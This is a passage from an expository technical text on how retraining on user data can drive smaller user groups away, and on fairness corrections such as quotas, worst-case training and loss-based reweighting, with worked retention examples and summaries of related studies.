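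## Whether the correction brings the smaller group back

A quota changes the next model's training data immediately, but it changes the prompts in later generations only if the disadvantaged group's users notice better service and stay. Wang and colleagues could test only the immediate effect, because r fell on a fixed schedule whatever the model did. Reweighting could lower the bias score in their experiments, but it could not slow the group's decline. They would have learned more by assuming several forms for F, the function that sets r from the test scores, and checking how strongly users must react before the decline stops.

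### A model of who stays

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the missing link. Their starting point is a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Speakers with those accents give up on it, and the next version has less of their speech to learn from. If N_k is the number of users in group k, then

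N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

where R_k is the group's average loss under the current model, ν(R_k) is the fraction of users who stay, and b_k is the number of new arrivals. Retention falls as the loss rises. If retention is constant, the group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals:

N_k = b_k / (1 − ν_k)

Suppose 300 people from each group start using the model in every period, and the model retains 90% of one group and 80% of the other per period. The groups settle at 3,000 and 1,500 users. The second group is half the size because its members leave at twice the rate. The table shows how a quota could change these numbers.

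| Case | Retention, larger group | Retention, smaller group | Users, larger group | Users, smaller group | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 33% |
| Quota, users respond | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Quota, users don't respond | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 33% |
| Quota, larger group also loses a little | 0.88 | 0.85 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 44% |

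In the second row the smaller group recovers slowly, with 1,575 users after one period, 1,778 after five and 1,902 after ten, so a developer who checked after a generation or two would see little change. In the third row nothing changes, and the developer has to keep the quota in place indefinitely.

Even when users respond, the developer may not be able to drop the quota later. At 2,000 users, the smaller group sends 40% of the prompts if every user sends the same number. If a model trained on a 40% share still retains 85% of the group, the new balance holds without the quota. If 85% retention requires a 50% share, dropping the quota lowers retention and the group shrinks again.

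The first and last rows have the same total number of users. Raising retention by one percentage point from the original rates adds 333 users to the larger group but only 79 to the smaller one, so a developer who cares only about the total has a reason to favor the group that is already well served.

### How minimising average loss can drive a group out

In the full model, retention depends on the loss, the loss depends on the training data, and the training data depends on who stayed. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this feedback loop can make two groups that start out equal become unequal.

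In their simplest example, the model must give everyone the same number θ. One group wants −1 and the other wants 1. The loss is the squared distance from the number a user wants, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. Minimising the average loss sets θ to the average of what current users want, which is 0 while the groups are equal. If one group becomes slightly larger, θ moves towards it, more of its members stay, and more of the other group leave. With equal arrivals, their stability condition implies that each period multiplies a small imbalance by

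ν + 2s

where ν is retention at the balanced point and s is the drop in retention per unit of extra loss. Both equal 1/e ≈ 0.37 here, so the imbalance grows by about 10% per period. The only other resting points give one group exactly the number it wants. But the runaway isn't automatic. With ν = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the factor is 0.7 and the imbalance dies out.

Another simulation tested a classifier on two groups, each with 1,000 new users per round. A single rule could serve both groups well, and the first models served both well. On most runs, however, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, because chance had made that group slightly smaller and each retraining then favored the other group a little more.

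Their alternative is another version of distributionally robust optimization, or worst-case training. For a chosen threshold η, the developer minimises the average of

max(ℓ − η, 0)²

This method ignores examples with a loss below η and gives the most weight to those far above it. Like the version described earlier, it limits the loss of any group whose share exceeds an assumed minimum. If that limit is low enough, the group's share also stays above the minimum in the next period. The required limit depends on the retention function, which a developer rarely knows, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify. In the simulation, the robust classifier's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

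The researchers also tested the method with 1,000 crowdworkers, who retyped tweets in either African American or mainstream American English using an autocomplete system. Among those given African American English tweets, robust training raised the fraction who said they would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. It slightly lowered the fraction among the others. If new users arrived at a constant rate, the increase would double the group's eventual size. However, the researchers assigned the tweets, so the participants didn't necessarily speak the dialect. The participants also only said what they would do, and the researchers simulated the later rounds.

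The participants' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a difference that the training loss did not capture. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) applied several common fairness rules, such as equal acceptance rates or equal false positive rates, to classifiers. The groups' shares still became severely skewed when users left because of errors that these rules did not equalise. Equalising the loss itself kept the shares in line with arrivals. A quota equalises the number of training examples, which users never see, so it helps retention only to the extent that more examples improve what users care about.

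### Corrections that may not settle

A loop can also settle into an unfair state. In performative prediction, a stable point is a model that already fits the data produced by its own deployment as well as possible, so retraining no longer changes it. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) construct a case where ordinary retraining reaches a stable point only after one group has disappeared from the data. In another case, the groups keep their sizes but the gap between their losses grows.

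They then examine two standard remedies. One adds a penalty on the variance of the groups' losses. The penalty can make the training objective non-convex, which removes the usual guarantee that repeated retraining converges, and their experiments confirm that retraining can then fail to converge.

The other remedy is repeated worst-case training. In the example, the best θ is again −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and a group's share rises as θ approaches its best value. The method gives the worse-served group 60% of the weight, which moves θ to 0.2. The other group is then worse served, so the next round moves θ to −0.2, and θ alternates between the two values forever.

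The swing in this example is better evidence against overcorrecting for the last round's losses than against worst-case training in general. It occurs because the developer fixes the worst-case weights using the old model's losses and then fits a new model to them. The method's definition requires the developer to choose the model against all permitted weights at once, which in this example gives θ = 0 immediately and keeps the groups equal.

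Jin and colleagues propose three gentler corrections. Two add a penalty on squared losses, either for each group or for each example, and the latter needs no group labels. The third is a form of reweighting. If p_s is a group's share of the data and L_s its loss in the previous round, its new weight is proportional to

p_s · (1 + ρL_s)

where ρ sets the strength of the correction. This rule also relies on the last round's losses, but in the example above it multiplies a small imbalance by about (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) each round, so the loop settles for any positive ρ.

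Unlike Wang and colleagues' quota, this weight depends on the model's loss on each group. Suppose the smaller group has 30% of the data and a loss of 1, while the larger one has a loss of 0.5. With ρ = 1, the smaller group's weight rises to 36%, and it returns to 30% once the losses are equal. The quota would give the smaller group 52.5% in both cases.

The convergence proofs assume a strongly convex loss, which rules out language models, and data that shifts only slightly when the model changes. The method also improved fairness in a test with a neural network on handwritten digits, so it may work outside those conditions. But Jin and colleagues' proof that a stronger correction never widens the gap in losses assumes that a larger gap in losses leads to a larger gap in participation. They programmed this response into their simulations, so the results don't show whether real users would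 react that way.

### Do badly served users leave?

Evidence from a music service suggests that poor recommendations can drive away users with niche tastes. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions between users and items. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Poor recommendations are a plausible cause, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many services they use.

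In their mathematical model, good recommendations make a group's members visit more often and bad ones make them visit less. If the popular group's share of the population exceeds a threshold, the niche group starts to leave. The threshold can be below one half, so this can happen even when the two groups are the same size. The threshold also changes with visiting rates. In one simulation, both groups' rates rose at first, the niche group's from 0.50 to about 0.51. Then the threshold dropped below the popular group's share, and the niche group left entirely. A small early recovery after a quota could therefore be temporary. Equalising the two groups' error rates reduced the problem in Shashidhar and colleagues' experiments.

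Disadvantaged users don't always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on an online platform and found that established minority drivers had about 12% lower odds of quitting than other established drivers. People may put up with worse treatment if they have no better alternative. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that Reddit users' political polarity was not significantly associated with whether they stayed, after accounting for how active and connected they were. Both results are reasons not to rely on the falling schedule's assumption that a group disadvantaged by a bias will shrink.

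Users of language models have alternatives. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which people's politics predicted their choice of model. Grok was relatively more popular with Republicans and Claude with Democrats, and 71% of participants went back to a model they had already favored. A group that has moved to a rival may therefore be slow to notice an improvement in the model it left, and its feedback may be improving the rival.

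Törnberg and colleagues tested this kind of divergence by training copies of the same model on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. With a small Qwen model, the two copies disagreed on 31.9% of new survey questions. They disagreed on 16.9% when half of each copy's feedback came from the general population instead, and on 3.8% when all of it did. Each figure comes from a single run. To get the same effect, rival companies would have to share feedback or collect it from people who don't use their products.

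### When no prompts are left

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, a group with constant arrivals never disappears. In the worked example, if nobody in the smaller group stayed, its 300 newcomers would still make up 9% of users.

That minimum disappears if people join because others like them already use the product. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform where, when a user leaves, the chance that the replacement comes from a given group equals that group's current share of users. A group that starts with 504 of 1,000 users ends with 8.9% of users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes a similar assumption about how new users arrive.

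If the 600 arrivals per period in the worked example divide according to the groups' current shares, the smaller group shrinks relative to the larger one by about 10% per period. Raising its retention from 0.80 to 0.85 halves that rate, but the decline stops only when both groups have equal retention.

At the end of the creative-writing schedule, the group has no prompts left, so the published rule divides by zero. The developer needs prompts from another source to fill the group's 1,500 places.

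Stored prompts are the easiest substitute. Wang and colleagues' pool had 6,253 creative prompts at the start, enough to fill 1,500 places in each of four generations with one response per prompt. Counting stored prompts in the formula would remove the division by zero. Stored prompts come from real people, including some who have since left, but they don't reflect new topics or needs. The developer may also lose the right to use them, for example if users ask for their data to be deleted.

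Collecting fresh data avoids that ageing but costs money. Wei and colleagues calculate the cheapest mix of real data that keeps chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. In an image experiment, they gave each class an invented cost per picture, from 1 for planes to 30 for frogs, and required each of four expensive classes to make up at least 8% of the output. An even mix of real pictures met that target when it made up 80% of the training data, at a cost of 65,600 per round. A mix concentrated on the four classes met it with about 33% real data and cost a third less.

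The method was less successful with text. The target for GPT-2 was 15% world news. Wei and colleagues used 40% in the calculation to allow for imperfect learning, but the model reached only 14%.

A developer could also have a language model write the missing prompts, but these may not resemble what the group would ask. According to research reviewed in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), language models simulating users tend to write long, polite and cooperative messages, much like an assistant's. One remedy is to train the simulator on real conversations, but that again requires records from the group that left.

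None of these substitutes directly brings anyone back, but they can keep the model good enough that a newcomer from the missing group has a reason to stay.

### When users' tastes change too

The retention models assume that people's tastes are fixed. In Wei and colleagues' loop, taste drifts towards what the model produces:

w_(t+1) = (1 − β) · w_t + β · φ_(t+1)

Here w_t describes the users' taste, φ_(t+1) is the average of the same features in the new model's output, and β is the speed at which taste adapts. If the output stays constant, taste moves 18% of the way towards it in 20 rounds when β = 0.01, and 88% when β = 0.1.

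Selection by users with an initial preference can strongly shift a model's output even when their taste changes slowly. In a test with GPT-2, simulated users began with a taste for sports news, and their taste changed slowly (β = 0.01). When the model trained only on the texts they selected, sports rose to over 90% of its output by the tenth round. In the image experiment, using real pictures for 90% of the training data kept the classes close to equal.

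These results treat all users as a single population. Wei and colleagues describe an extension to several groups, in which each group has its own taste w_g and speed β_g, and the next model learns from a mixture of the groups' selections. They leave its analysis to future work, including whether the groups' tastes converge and how one group's choices change another's taste through the shared model. The extension also keeps group sizes fixed, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues let sizes change but keep tastes fixed. In a real product, both could change at once.

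Retention is hard to use as a test of the correction. Members of the smaller group might stay because the model serves them better or because they have come to like what it already produces, and user counts would look the same in either case. To distinguish the two, a developer could ask people from the group who don't use the model to rate its responses. If the non-users' ratings stay low while retention rises, the users have probably adapted to the model.
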